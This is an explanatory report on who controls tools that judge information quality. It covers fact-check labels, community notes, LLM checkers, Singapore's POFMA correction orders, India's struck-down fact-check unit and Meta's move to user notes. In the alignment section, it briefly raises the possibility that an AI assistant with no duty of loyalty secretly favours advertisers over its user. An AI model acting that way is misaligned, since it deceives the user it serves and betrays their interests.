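# User-controlled and platform-controlled AI tools for judging information quality

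## What an information-quality tool decides, and who can control it

An information-quality tool is software that shows readers how far to trust a post, claim or source, or that changes what they see on that basis. Familiar examples are a corrective note under a viral post and a warning screen over a doctored photograph. Other tools are not visible to the reader, such as those a platform uses to move doubtful posts down the feed. Governments, social media companies, ratings firms, volunteers and university researchers all run such tools. Readers can also ask how far to trust something using a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can read, classify and write prose.

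Labels are visible marks or notes attached to content that comment on its accuracy or source. They became common around 2020. Wihbey, Kopec and Sandler's *Informational Quality Labeling on Social Media* describes labelling as a middle way between leaving a post alone and removing or demoting it. It reports that Facebook labelled about 180 million messages during the 2020 US election season, and Twitter about 300,000. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), by a consortium of fact-checkers and academics, reports that several major platforms cut back their fact-checking programmes and staff in early 2025.

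Every tool for judging information quality applies a standard, meaning a rule or body of judgement that determines what counts as good information. In a platform-controlled tool, the platform's owner sets the standard, runs the system and can change or end it for everyone. In a user-controlled tool, the reader chooses whose standard or which model applies, and can change that choice or switch the tool off. Many tools fall between the two.

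### What happens to one false post

Suppose a post reads: "University study: 40% of children who got the new flu vaccine ended up in hospital." The study is real, but its researchers looked at children who were already in hospital with flu and found that 40% of them had had the vaccine. The post falsely presents this figure as the share of vaccinated children who ended up in hospital.

First, someone or something has to pick this post out of the millions that appear that day. Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues run a competition in automated fact-checking, and their paper, *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), lists the steps that professional fact-checkers follow. They decide whether a claim is worth checking, look for earlier checks of the same claim (false claims come back reworded), gather further evidence, reach a verdict and write it up. A classifier, user complaints, a volunteer's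 curiosity or a reader's own question can determine which posts are picked. A post that isn't picked gets no label, however good the later steps are.

Next, the tool needs evidence. The flu post names no authors and links to nothing, as is normal on social media, where people refer to research as "a Stanford study" without further detail. Struß and colleagues devote one of the competition's tasks to matching such posts with the papers they refer to, because a checker needs the original paper to see whether the post reports it fairly. An LLM without web access can rely only on its training, which is little help with a study published last week.

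A tool's verdict depends on the standard it applies. The same claim can pass a check of whether its number appears in the source and fail a check of whether an ordinary reader would come away with a false belief. Some tools score the website or account that published a claim without examining the claim itself. Others display a correction only if people who usually disagree both rate it helpful, a rule known as bridging. Science Feedback's data show how much the choice of standard matters. Professional fact-checkers sorted posts from October 2025 into categories, and about 15% of the Facebook posts they sampled were false or misleading. Including abusive posts and "borderline" ones, which feed a misleading story without stating an outright falsehood, raised the figure to about 34% of the same sample.

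Last, the tool has to act on the verdict. It can attach a label, reply in a chat window, or re-rank the feed, changing the order of posts without necessarily deleting or labelling any. Wihbey and colleagues describe how Facebook combined two of these: when an outside fact-checker faulted a post, the company could label it and show it to fewer people. Readers can see and dispute a label, but they have no way to see that a post's reach was reduced. The wording of a verdict also matters. *Althea* (2026), a study of an AI fact-checking assistant, describes a case in which the AI search engine Perplexity put a correct verdict beneath an opening line that called the claim "mostly true". The Althea assistant shows signals such as a source's political leaning and factual record, and lets the reader weigh them.

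### Five questions about control

Different people can control different steps of an information-quality tool, so there is rarely one answer to who controls it. It is more useful to ask who sets the standard, who runs the model, who sees the result, who can change the tool or stop using it, and who grants access to the content.

Different parties can control the standard and the model. On X, automated accounts now draft some of the notes that appear under posts, and human raters judge them. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field evaluation of these notes, describes the raters as a diverse group who chose to take part. The company that trained the LLM influences what a draft contains but does not decide whether the public sees it.

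A checker's mistake can mislead everyone who sees its result. If it wrongly flags a true post on everyone's screen, the public may come to think the matter is disputed. The same error in one person's private filter misleads only that person, but nobody else can catch it.

The option to quit a tool protects people less than it seems to. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that the developer of an AI assistant keeps control over its behaviour, and that the user's remedies (adjusting the settings, disclosing less, walking away) do not guard against choices the developer makes for reasons unrelated to the user's welfare. The problem is worse with a fact-checker. People use one because they cannot easily check its verdicts themselves, so they may not notice when the verdicts drift and they have reason to leave. Lange's argument is about long-running private assistants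 and is weaker for public labels, which journalists and researchers can test and complain about.

Access to content is the question most easily overlooked. Science Feedback's consortium asked six platforms for a random sample of public posts, under a provision of the EU's Digital Services Act that gives researchers a right to such data. Only LinkedIn supplied one. TikTok and YouTube opened their programming interfaces, and for the other three the consortium had to use search functions and third-party tools. Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* that platforms have restricted these interfaces since 2018, which pushes researchers towards scraping and browser extensions, methods with their own biases. Anyone who wants to build a checker faces the same obstacle. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) envisions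 a tool that provides helpful context on misleading content anywhere on the internet, which would need either the consent of a great many sites or to run in the reader's browser.

A reader can run a tool on her own device or in her browser (a "client-side" tool) without controlling the standard it applies. For example, a browser extension might look up the address of each page she opens in a list that the vendor maintains, then put a green or red icon beside the headline. Even if all of this happens on her laptop, the vendor decides which sites get green, and she can only keep the extension or remove it. She would have more say over the standard with a labelling service that she picked from a dozen others and could replace tomorrow, even if it ran on a stranger's server.

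An open-weight model, which its developer publishes for anyone to download, comes closer to joining the two. Nobody can revise the copy on a user's disk without her knowledge. But its training still shaped which sources it treats as reliable, and Lange leaves open who, if anyone, owes the user a duty in that case.

### Whose interest the tool serves

Someone who calls a tool aligned to a person claims that its behaviour tracks what that person wants or what is good for them, which are different things. Gabriel and Keeling (2024), in the value-alignment chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, list instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what a person's choices suggest they want), informed preferences, interests and values as possible targets. They warn against relying on revealed preferences, since people click on things that do them no good.

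A mother who has seen the flu post and half believes it may want the tool to hide anything that lectures her about vaccines. Her considered interest is what she would want if she knew the facts and had thought them over. She would presumably want her child to stay well, so the correction serves that interest. The operator has a different interest. Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving social media for democratic discourse*, argue that platforms optimise for engagement because it brings advertising revenue, and that this conflicts with the needs of public debate, although they think a healthier design could be profitable in the long run by building trust. A chatbot company may be similarly tempted. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that an assistant with no legal duty of loyalty could put an advertiser ahead of the user without the user knowing. The public also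 has an interest in the health of other people's children and in having some facts that everyone can argue from.

Gabriel and Keeling count a system as misaligned when it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, and several of their cases apply here. A feed that promotes the flu post because it provokes people favours the operator over the reader. A filter that hides every unwelcome correction may favour the user over society. A compulsory label that restricts readers too much for a collective goal favours society over the user.

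The hard part is deciding who defines a reader's considered interest. A tool that overrides her wishes for her own good is only as trustworthy as the people who defined that good. Gabriel and Keeling hold that an assistant is aligned with a user when it benefits her at her request and in the way she expects, which rules out trying to improve her in secret. This condition does little to address the case of the mother who asked for her filter and got what she expected, so their account adds limits for the sake of other people. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, likewise hold that it matters whether AI models fit collective norms for forming beliefs as well as individual ones.

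Capture happens when a tool comes to serve an owner, a government, a vendor or an organised group instead of the people who rely on it. It can happen through any of the five points of control. A minister can define embarrassing facts as false, a vendor can give lenient ratings to the publishers that pay it, a model's owner can rewrite its instructions, and a coordinated group can flood a rating system. A platform can also deny a rival checker data, which leaves its own checker as the only one.

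### How often a flag is right

A tool can serve the right people and still mislead them. Suppose that 5% of posts are false, and that a checker is right 90% of the time on false posts and 90% of the time on true ones. Give it 1,000 posts. It flags 45 of the 50 false ones, and it also flags 95 of the 950 true ones. That makes 140 flags, of which 45 are correct, or about 32%. In general, if *p* is the share of posts that are false, *s* the share of false posts the checker flags and *f* the share of true posts it flags by mistake, then

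share of flags that are correct = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Reading "the checker flags 90% of false posts" as "90% of flagged posts are false" repeats the mistake in the flu post. Psychologists call this the base-rate fallacy, and *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measures the damage it did in a working dataset assembled by an automatic detector. Overall accuracy hides the problem, because this checker is correct on 90% of posts, while a program that never flagged anything would be correct on about 95%.

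For 90% of its flags to be correct at the same base rate, the checker would have to cut its false alarms from 10% of true posts to about 0.5%. Choosing what to check helps just as much. If users or editors send the checker only suspicious posts, and half of those are false, then 90% of its flags are correct with no improvement in the model.

Real base rates vary widely. Science Feedback found that false or misleading posts made up about 1% of its sample on LinkedIn and 25% on TikTok, weighted by views. The same 90% checker's flags would be correct about 8% of the time at the lower rate and 75% at the higher. The samples covered only five contentious subjects, including health and the war in Ukraine, so the share across a whole feed is probably lower. The rates are also uncertain. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated 7.6% for Slovak posts, but the plausible range was 4.5% to 16.7% once they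 allowed for the choice of search keywords. Across that range, 30% to 64% of the checker's flags would be correct.

A cautious tool can raise the share of its flags that are correct by flagging very little, so coverage, the share of false or misleading items that receive a visible label, also matters. A checker that caught 30% of false posts and wrongly flagged 0.5% of true ones would be right in about three flags out of four, but it would leave 70% of the false posts unmarked. Science Feedback measured coverage for a different kind of label, one that marks posts as AI-made, and found that 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation in its sample carried one.

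Neither number measures whether people end up judging better. Researchers measure that with discernment, which is how much more people believe or share true items than false ones. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* why it should be the main measure, calculated as the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. Suppose a warning lowers belief in false posts from 3 to 2 on a seven-point scale, but also lowers belief in true posts from 5 to 4. Discernment has not changed, and because true posts are far more common, the warning may have done net harm.

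This happens in practice, at least with LLMs. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) briefed LLMs on the persuasion tricks that false claims tend to use, then asked them to rate claims about events later than their training data. The gap between Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings of true and false claims fell from 0.88 points to 0.44, because it rated the true ones as less credible. When the researchers added a reminder that a persuasive style does not make a claim false, the gap rose to 1.96. Among 749 US adults, the full briefing produced no significant gain on average, but a gain of 0.42 points on claims they found unfamiliar.

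### Nine cases

The table places nine tools, or families of tools, by the five questions, roughly from central control to control by the reader.

| Case | Who sets the standard | Who runs the system | Who sees the result | Who can change or leave it | Who grants access to content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government labels in Singapore and India | Ministers or a government unit | Officials | The public | Government and courts | Posts are public; in Singapore the law binds platforms |
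| Meta's labels and notes | Professional fact-checkers, then, in the US, users | Meta | All users | Meta | Meta |
| Community Notes on X | Volunteer raters, under X's bridging rule | X | All users | X | X |
| AI-written notes on X | The same raters and rule | Outside developers draft; X scores | All users | X | X |
| Asking Grok | Grok's developer | Grok's developer | The asker, and others if the reply is public | The developer; a reader can choose not to ask | X, under the same owner |
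| NewsGuard | NewsGuard's staff | NewsGuard | People who use the extension | NewsGuard; a reader can uninstall | The reader's browser |
| Feed-changing extensions | The extension's authors, sometimes the reader | The authors, often with an outside LLM | People who install it | The reader, by settings or removal | The browser; the platform can obstruct |
| Bluesky feeds and labels | Services the reader picks, above Bluesky's own rules | Those services and Bluesky | People who subscribe | The reader | An open protocol |
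| Proposed personal AI checkers | The reader, within the model's limits | A model company or the reader's device | The reader | The reader, and whoever updates the model | Platforms or the browser |

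## Governments that label falsehoods: Singapore and India

In Singapore, any government minister can declare an online statement false and order its author to publish a notice saying so. India's central government tried in 2023 to give itself a similar power over claims about its own work, but the Bombay High Court struck down the rule in 2024. Under both systems, the state sets the standard, and readers cannot choose another or opt out.

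### How a correction order works in Singapore

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) took effect in October 2019. The official text, Singapore Statutes Online's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation* (2019), allows a minister to act when someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore and the minister considers it in the public interest to act. Both conditions are broad. A statement counts as false if it is misleading, even if only in part or in context, so the flu-vaccine post would qualify even though its 40% figure does appear in the study. The public interest, as the text defines it, includes security, public health, and preventing "a diminution of public confidence" in the government.

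The minister instructs the POFMA Office, a government unit that must comply, and the office sends the author a correction direction. By a set deadline, the author must post a notice to state that the statement is false, give the facts (or a link to them), or do both. The original post stays up unedited. The direction applies even if the author lives abroad or didn't know the statement was false, and the author pays any costs. An individual who ignores the direction without a reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to S$20,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both.

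A minister can also issue a "targeted" correction direction, which requires a platform company such as Meta to show the notice to every user in Singapore who opens the post. The government can require platforms it names in regulations to notify people who saw the post earlier. The notice must be conspicuous, close to the statement and readable without clicking through to another page. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development and Information instructed POFMA Office* (2025) records such orders to Meta and X in September 2025, after non-compliance. The Act also lets ministers order a statement taken down, or have internet providers block a site that does not comply.

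Anyone who objects must first ask the same minister to change or cancel the order. According to the POFMA Office's *Application Form*, a decision should come within two working days, and no reply counts as a refusal. The recipient then has 14 days to appeal to the High Court, which can set the order aside on only three grounds: the recipient did not communicate the statement, the statement is true or is not a statement of fact, or compliance is technically impossible. Judges cannot overrule the minister on whether the order served the public interest. The notice normally stays up during the application and appeal.

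### A proportion of what?

The opposition Singapore Democratic Party received three of the earliest orders in December 2019, over an article and two Facebook posts about jobs. The Singapore Court of Appeal described the dispute in *The Online Citizen Pte Ltd v Attorney-General* (2021). The party's article mentioned "a rising proportion of Singapore PMETs getting retrenched". PMETs are professionals, managers, executives and technicians, and "retrenched" means laid off. The Minister for Manpower took this to mean that layoffs among local PMETs were increasing. The party had until 4 p.m. the next day to display a notice that included the statement "There is no rising trend of local PMET retrenchment."

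In court, the party argued that it had meant PMETs were a growing share of all the locals who lost their jobs. That can be true while PMET layoffs fall, if other layoffs fall faster, and a newspaper had run the headline "PMETs make up rising share of retrenched locals" nine months earlier. The High Court judge pointed out that the article never specified what the proportion was of. He rejected both the party's reading and the government's main reading, that the absolute number of layoffs was rising. He upheld the order on the government's fallback reading, that a growing proportion of all local PMETs were losing their jobs. Unlike the flu post, which misled by swapping one denominator for another, the article gave no denominator, so the label depended on which one the minister and the court supplied.

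The Court of Appeal later set a test for such cases, which Singapore Courts' *Deconstructing the legal contours of POFMA* summarises. A court starts from the meaning the minister intended to act against. It then asks whether an appreciable part of the Singapore audience could reasonably read the material that way, and whether that meaning is a false statement of fact that reached anyone in the country. If a sentence has several reasonable readings, one false reading is enough. This protects readers who would read it that way, but a notice that only calls the statement false doesn't tell anyone that another reading may be true. The SDP won part of its appeal in October 2021, almost 22 months after its notices were due.

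The same judgment settled who bears the burden of proof, on which two High Court judges had disagreed. The judge in the SDP's case had placed it on the minister because free speech was the starting point and the government usually has far more information than the person it is correcting. The Global Legal Post's *Singapore judge rules burden of proof lies with government* reports that he also reasoned that if the burden lay on the speaker, the minister would win whenever neither side produced any evidence. The Court of Appeal placed it on the recipient of the correction, who must make out a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to call for an answer. The court reasoned that the law presumes officials act properly, that speakers could otherwise bring baseless challenges, and that ministers already have to give their grounds, which a challenger can then address. But it refused to treat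 a statement as false merely because a minister had said so, a position it called "untenable" (Malay Mail, 2021).

The burden is heaviest for claims about what happens inside the state. In January 2020 The Online Citizen, a news site, repeated a Malaysian group's allegation about executions in Changi Prison. An anonymous prison officer had told the group that staff had instructions to break a prisoner's neck by kicking it if the rope snapped. The Minister for Home Affairs ordered the site to publish a correction by eight the next morning, stating that the prison service used no such procedure. The site argued that it had only reported the allegation, and lost in both courts. The allegation may well have been false, but a news site has no access to an execution chamber, and anyone who could confirm or refute the story from inside works for the government.

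### How often, against whom, and to what effect

Ministers use the power fairly rarely. The POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026) counts 92 cases since 2019, or about 14 a year. These cases led to 146 correction directions and 39 targeted directions to platforms. By July 2026, no minister had used the Act's powers to make an author or a platform take down an individual statement, although five orders blocked access to websites. Of the 38 cases from 2020 to early 2023, 21 concerned Covid-19. At this rate, the notices can cover only a tiny part of the falsehoods online.

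Many of the orders go to opposition figures and critics of the government. Asia Sentinel's *Singapore's 'Fake News' Law* reported 35 orders against opposition parties and politicians, at least a third of the total at the time. Asia Sentinel has itself received an order, but a specialist quoted in *Five years of Pofma* (2024), published by Singapore's main daily, The Straits Times, also observed that ministers generally act against prominent political figures and activists. The Online Citizen and its affiliated pages had received 25 correction directions by April 2026, about one in six of all those issued.

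These counts cannot show bias by themselves, because nobody knows what share of Singapore's false political claims comes from the opposition. The digital ministry (MDDI, 2026) points out that The Online Citizen challenged only three of the orders it received in court, lost each time, and left 20 others undisputed. This is limited evidence that the notices were accurate, because a small publisher that bears the burden of proof may decide not to sue even when it thinks it is right.

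The government has difficulty getting corrections to the people who saw the original claim. In 2023 a minister told Parliament that a correction notice should reach at least as many readers as the falsehood did, "though often this may be difficult to achieve" (reproduced in the Leader of the Opposition's *Inclusion of POFMA Correction Direction on Main Page of Asia Sentinel Website*, 2023). In March 2026 the government ordered The Online Citizen to publish a correction in The Straits Times as well as on its own pages, which MDDI said would make the facts available beyond the online audience. By then the government had twice listed the site as a "declared online location", a status that requires a standing warning to readers and bars the owner from earning money from the site.

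There is little evidence about how the notices affect readers. *How Effective is POFMA in Battling Online Falsehoods?* (2024), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports a 2023 survey with 1,004 responses. Over half agreed that the law was effective in preventing the spread of falsehoods, and slightly more than a third agreed that it stopped people from creating them. In each of ten examples, more than 80% said they believed the official clarification over the original post. RSIS concludes that the law is fit for purpose, but the survey measured what people said they believed. A test of discernment would also need true posts and a comparison group that saw no notices. In this survey, people who trust every official correction would do as well as people who can tell sound corrections from mistaken ones.

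The law may also affect people who never receive an order. *Civil Society Responses to Singapore's Online "Fake News" Law* (Teo, 2021) draws on interviews with 17 journalists, academics and activists in Singapore, and describes the law as a distinctive form of censorship because of its emphasis on truth and credibility. Seventeen interviews with people from the groups most likely to receive an order cannot show how common these effects are, but they help explain why a notice might hurt even when the post stays up, since journalists and activists depend on readers believing them.

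### India's fact-check unit

India's government instead relied on platforms' legal immunity. In 2023 it amended its rules for online intermediaries to provide for a fact-check unit, which would identify "fake, false or misleading" content about the central government's business. Verfassungsblog's *Absolute Truths and Absolutist Control* (2024) notes that the unit would operate under the central government and probably consist entirely of its appointees. Indian law protects platforms from liability for what users post, provided they follow the rules. A platform that kept a post online after the unit had flagged it risked losing that protection and having to defend the post in court. A cautious company would remove the post rather than risk its immunity over one user's complaint about a ministry.

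The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and other media groups challenged the rule. Two judges of the Bombay High Court split in January 2024, and a third, Justice A. S. Chandurkar, sided against the government on 20 September. The court formally struck the rule down six days later (Khatoon, 2024, *Bombay High Court Strikes Down the Controversial IT Amendment Rules*). According to *Centre’s Fact Check Unit Unconstitutional*, a summary by the law firm Fox Mandal, the court found that the rule violated the constitutional rights to equality, to free speech and to practise a profession, and went beyond what the parent Act allowed the government to do by regulation. NDTV reported that Justice Chandurkar also found the phrase "fake, false and misleading" vague. The objection that has lasted beyond the case is that the rule made the government the final judge of "fake news" about itself,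 and Bar and Bench's *Five reasons why Bombay High Court struck down IT Rules Amendment* lists it first.

Indian officials can still order platforms to take content down under section 79(3)(b) of the Information Technology Act, and the government runs a portal called Sahyog for this purpose. *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* (Singh, 2026) reports that posts by journalists, political parties and activists are increasingly disappearing after such orders, with little transparency or legal recourse. In August 2026 the Supreme Court halted challenges to the portal in two high courts after the government asked it to decide the matter itself (Hindustan Times, *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog portal*, 2026). The rules do not require anyone to tell users about an order against them, but in October a high court held that natural justice requires it (Hindustan Times, *In spotlight after HC ruling*,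 2026). Indian readers may never learn that a removed post existed, unlike readers in Singapore, who see the disputed post with the government's objection attached.

### The state judging claims about itself

The first argument for a system like Singapore's is speed. MDDI argues that falsehoods travel further than facts and damage "the shared factual basis upon which debate can take place", and a minister can have a notice in place overnight. The second argument is accountability. The POFMA Office announces its orders publicly, the ministers behind them have to give grounds, and a judge can overrule them. None of this is true when a platform quietly shows a post to fewer people. The Court of Appeal added that an order does not restrict free speech, since the author can keep the post up and tell readers that the order is under challenge. These are real advantages over Indian takedowns.

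Critics object that ministers can have a conflict of interest when they order corrections. The minister who ordered the correction about hangings, for example, is responsible for the prisons. The same ministry later rejected an SDP request to change an order about why prosecutors had charged three women over a march in support of Palestinians. Singapore Law Watch's *Shanmugam rejects SDPs appeal to change Pofma directive* reports the party's complaint that it had never made the statement the order attributed to it. The Act partly addresses the conflict of interest. The Parliament of Singapore's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Bill* (2019) provides for an "alternate authority" to decide during election periods. Ministers decide at all other times, and one of their lawful reasons for issuing an order is to protect public confidence in the government.

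Court appeals can correct wrong notices, but they don't address missing ones. Only a minister can start the process, so an opposition politician who thinks a minister has misled the public cannot have a notice put on the minister's post. Even if every notice were accurate, the notices as a whole could mislead by suggesting that falsehoods come mostly from the government's critics. A government could capture the system in this way, through its choice of what to check. An independent body that also took complaints against ministers would partly address this problem. Governments can also put pressure on labelers they don't run, as US officials have done with NewsGuard, a private firm that rates publishers.

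Some governments require labels that show where content came from, not whether it is true. China's rules on AI-generated content and the EU's AI Act require companies to mark certain material as made by AI. An AI-generated diagram can be correct, and a person could have written the flu post. The government therefore does not have to judge claims about itself, but readers who take "made by AI" to mean "false" will doubt some true claims.

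## Meta's move from professional fact-checkers to user notes

Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, worked with professional fact-checkers for eight years. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that it would end the programme in the United States and have users write and rate corrective notes instead. Meta changed the standard for all its American users by its own decision, whereas Singapore's system rests on an Act of Parliament and India's rests on a rule that judges could strike down.

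### How a fact-check became a label

Meta's fact-checking programme began in December 2016. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of how user notes depend on professional fact-checking, explains that partners needed certification from the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) or membership of its European counterpart. Meta grouped posts on subjects such as Covid-19 or an election and showed them to its partners. According to PolitiFact, one of the American partners, fact-checkers chose claims by their own editorial rules, did original reporting and then rated the posts.

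When a fact-checker rated a post "false", "altered" or "partly false", Meta decided what to do about it. Meta could show the post to fewer people, stop recommending it and refuse to run it as an advert, according to *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) by the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions. Meta also put a notice on the post and told the person who had posted it, who could appeal. Meta did not let fact-checkers rate politicians' opinions and speech, or posts without a verifiable claim.

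A fact-checker who traced the flu post's 40% figure to its source might have rated the post partly false. Meta's software would then have looked for copies and labelled those too, with no further checking. This let a few organisations label a very large number of posts. In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Mündges (2026) uses Meta's own reports to show that the company put fact-check labels on about 49.3 million pieces of content during 2025 in the EU, where the programme still runs.

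The fact-checkers were not fully independent of Meta. In 2024 Meta was one of the two largest sources of income for fact-checking organisations, and *Community Notes* reports that 7.8% of them depended almost entirely on its funding.

### What warning labels do to readers

The best evidence on such labels comes from Martel and Rand's *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024), which pooled 21 online experiments with 14,133 Americans. Each participant saw 12 to 36 headlines, some true and some false, and either rated their accuracy or said how likely they were to share them. The researchers randomly assigned people to see either no labels or fact-checker warnings on most of the false headlines.

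The warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%, compared with the group that saw none. These are relative reductions, so if 30 in 100 readers would believe a headline without a warning, about 22 would believe it with one.

Many researchers had suspected that warnings would fail or backfire with people who distrust fact-checkers. To test this, Martel and Rand first validated an eight-question measure of trust on 1,000 social media users. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's research summary, *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), reports that people further to the right trusted fact-checkers less, and that Republicans who knew more about the news were even more distrustful. Yet the warnings reduced belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7% among the most distrustful participants. One possible reason is that people accept a verdict on a particular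 headline while distrusting how checkers choose headlines. Another is that some people who report distrust in surveys are expressing party loyalty.

The experiments showed warnings only on false headlines, so the results apply only to a checker that raises no false alarms. They also measured what participants said they would share, which may differ from what they do share, and did not test reduced reach, the other half of Meta's programme. Meta's own data come from real use but are harder to interpret. *Fact-checking works* (2024), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, cites Meta's finding that at least 53% of European users who were about to share a labelled post decided against it when they saw the warning. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have changed their minds anyway.

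Labels may also affect unlabeled posts. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* describes an experiment in which people who saw warnings on some headlines assumed that the rest were accurate, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. Other studies of warnings have conflicting results, but if the effect is real, labeling only a few false posts could make the others more believable.

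Some evidence favours notes written by users. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, people rated their trust in different corrections from 0 to 1. Flags without an explanation scored 0.59 when they came from experts and 0.57 when they came from users, while user notes that explained why the post was misleading scored 0.63. Trump supporters gave the explained notes 0.58 and Biden supporters gave them 0.68. The improvement seems to come from the explanation, which an expert could write too. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) finds the earlier evidence mixed on who should issue a warning, though in one experiment warnings from fact-checkers discouraged sharing more than warnings from the public or from an AI.

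### January 2025

Zuckerberg announced the change in a five-minute video on 7 January, less than two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office. *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact* (Sanders and Catalanello, 2025) reports that he cited the political climate after Trump's victory and a wish to return to "free expression". That March, in a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta predicted that notes would be "less biased" than the old programme and would eventually work on a larger scale.

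Critics saw the decision as Meta making peace with the new administration. In the New York Times article *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term*, Isaac and Schleifer (2025) reported that Meta's executives had been trying since the election to repair their relations with conservatives, and that Trump and his allies were pleased. Mantzarlis (2026) calls the decision "a sop to the Trump administration" in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, an article for Indicator, a publication about online deception.

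Both accounts can be true. Conservatives did distrust the fact-checkers, which gave Meta a reason to look for labels they would accept, and the timing suggests that it also wanted to please the people about to take power. The charge of bias is harder to judge. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy cites studies finding that misinformation in the US is concentrated among conservatives, so even an unbiased checker would label more of their posts. As with the orders against Singapore's opposition, the number of labels each side receives doesn't show whether the labeller is fair.

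US users who valued the fact-checkers' labels could not choose to keep them. Meta did not have to persuade its users or partners, or show that the new system worked better. It could not have shown this when it announced the change in January 2025, because it only began testing notes in March.

### What a note does differently

Meta's published rules, *Community Notes*, let adults with accounts more than six months old apply to become contributors. A note can have up to 500 characters and must link to a source. It appears only if it passes a bridging rule, which uses past ratings to infer which contributors usually disagree. Meta built the rule on X's published code.

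Contributors can add notes to opinions and politicians' posts, which the old system didn't cover. But a note carries no penalty, so a false post can spread as widely after the note as before it. One advantage for readers is that they can see a note, unlike a cut in reach.

The biggest practical difference between the two systems is how they handle copies of a post. Mündges, who speaks for European fact-checkers, writes that every duplicate has to go through the whole notes process again. But under Meta's current rules, when its software finds a nearly identical post in the same app, Meta asks contributors whether the note belongs there too and adds it if enough of them agree. This is quicker than writing a new note, but people still have to vote on something the old system did automatically.

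### Counting notes

Participation was low at first. *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) cites Meta's figures from September 2025, when about 70,000 active contributors had written 15,000 notes, roughly 900 of which (6%) had appeared publicly. A year later Meta reported 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and said more than 200 million Americans had seen a note in July 2026 alone. It also told Mantzarlis that on a given day it now labels twice as many posts with notes as it did under the American fact-checking programme.

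That last statement is hard to reconcile with other figures. Meta reports an average of 240 published notes a day, and half of that would be 120, a tiny number compared with Facebook's 180 million labels in the 2020 election season. Meta is most likely comparing notes with individual fact-checks and leaving out the copies that its software labelled afterwards, but it has not published the American figures needed to check this. Mündges does the opposite, comparing 50,000 American notes with 49.3 million European labels. This exaggerates the gap because he counts each note once but every labelled copy separately, and neither his comparison nor Meta's measures coverage.

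Mantzarlis looked at Instagram posts that the American bureau of AFP, a news agency with a large fact-checking operation, had debunked since April 2025, and found that 3.0% carried a note. For posts on X that AFP had debunked, the figure was 20.5%. The Instagram posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election.

These percentages measure how often users' notes reach the posts that one group of professionals chose to check. Users may be correcting other false posts that AFP never looked at, and the sample leaves out Facebook and Threads. Meta's spokesperson replied that its programme is newer than X's and needs time. Still, this is a reasonable test of a replacement, because under the old programme a partner's false rating triggered the label. Most of the posts AFP debunked on Instagram now stay up with no correction.

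The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first nationwide vote since the change. In *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians* (2026), Mantzarlis collected 6,519 notes that appeared between 4 October and 3 November and used an LLM to pick out those about American politics. He checked 5% of its decisions by hand and agreed with 90% of those. About a quarter of the notes, 1,669, were political, or about 54 a day across three platforms. Some corrected politicians' own claims, which Meta's fact-checkers could not do. Many others weren't fact-checks, and offered opinions or unnecessary context.

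Mantzarlis could do this only because the web page where Meta displays about 40 recent notes also exposed a fuller data feed. Meta had told the Oversight Board that it would publish data comparable to X's, including the ratings each note received, but had not done so by November. Outsiders can therefore study the notes that succeeded but not those that raters rejected. They cannot check whether accurate notes on divisive subjects fail more often, or whether organised groups have tried to manipulate the ratings.

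### Latin America and the Oversight Board

In 2025, Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries to leave out when it expanded user notes beyond the United States. The Board answered in March 2026 that Meta should at first omit countries with repressive governments, a history of large disinformation networks, or an ongoing crisis or conflict. It doubted that notes could do much about harmful misinformation, because few appear and those that do appear late. It also warned that the rating system may fail to detect a country's important political divisions. An expert it consulted gave the example of a country split between liberals and conservatives whose contributors rate notes according to their feelings about a soccer star. The system would then look for agreement between the player's fans and critics instead of between liberals and conservatives.

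Meta's formal reply, *Community Notes PAO* (2026), committed the company to implementing the Board's recommendation "in part". Meta promised to keep the Board informed about its criteria, which it said might include a risk matrix and delays around elections.

On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, from Mexico to Argentina, but not in Brazil, its largest market in the region. People in the test can sign up and write notes, but the public doesn't see them, and fact-checking continues for now. Meta says in its rules that once it is confident in the product it will start publishing notes and move away from the fact-checkers. It has given no date. Mündges points out that Meta also hasn't defined success, since it has set no target for the share of viral falsehoods that should get a note or for how quickly they should get one.

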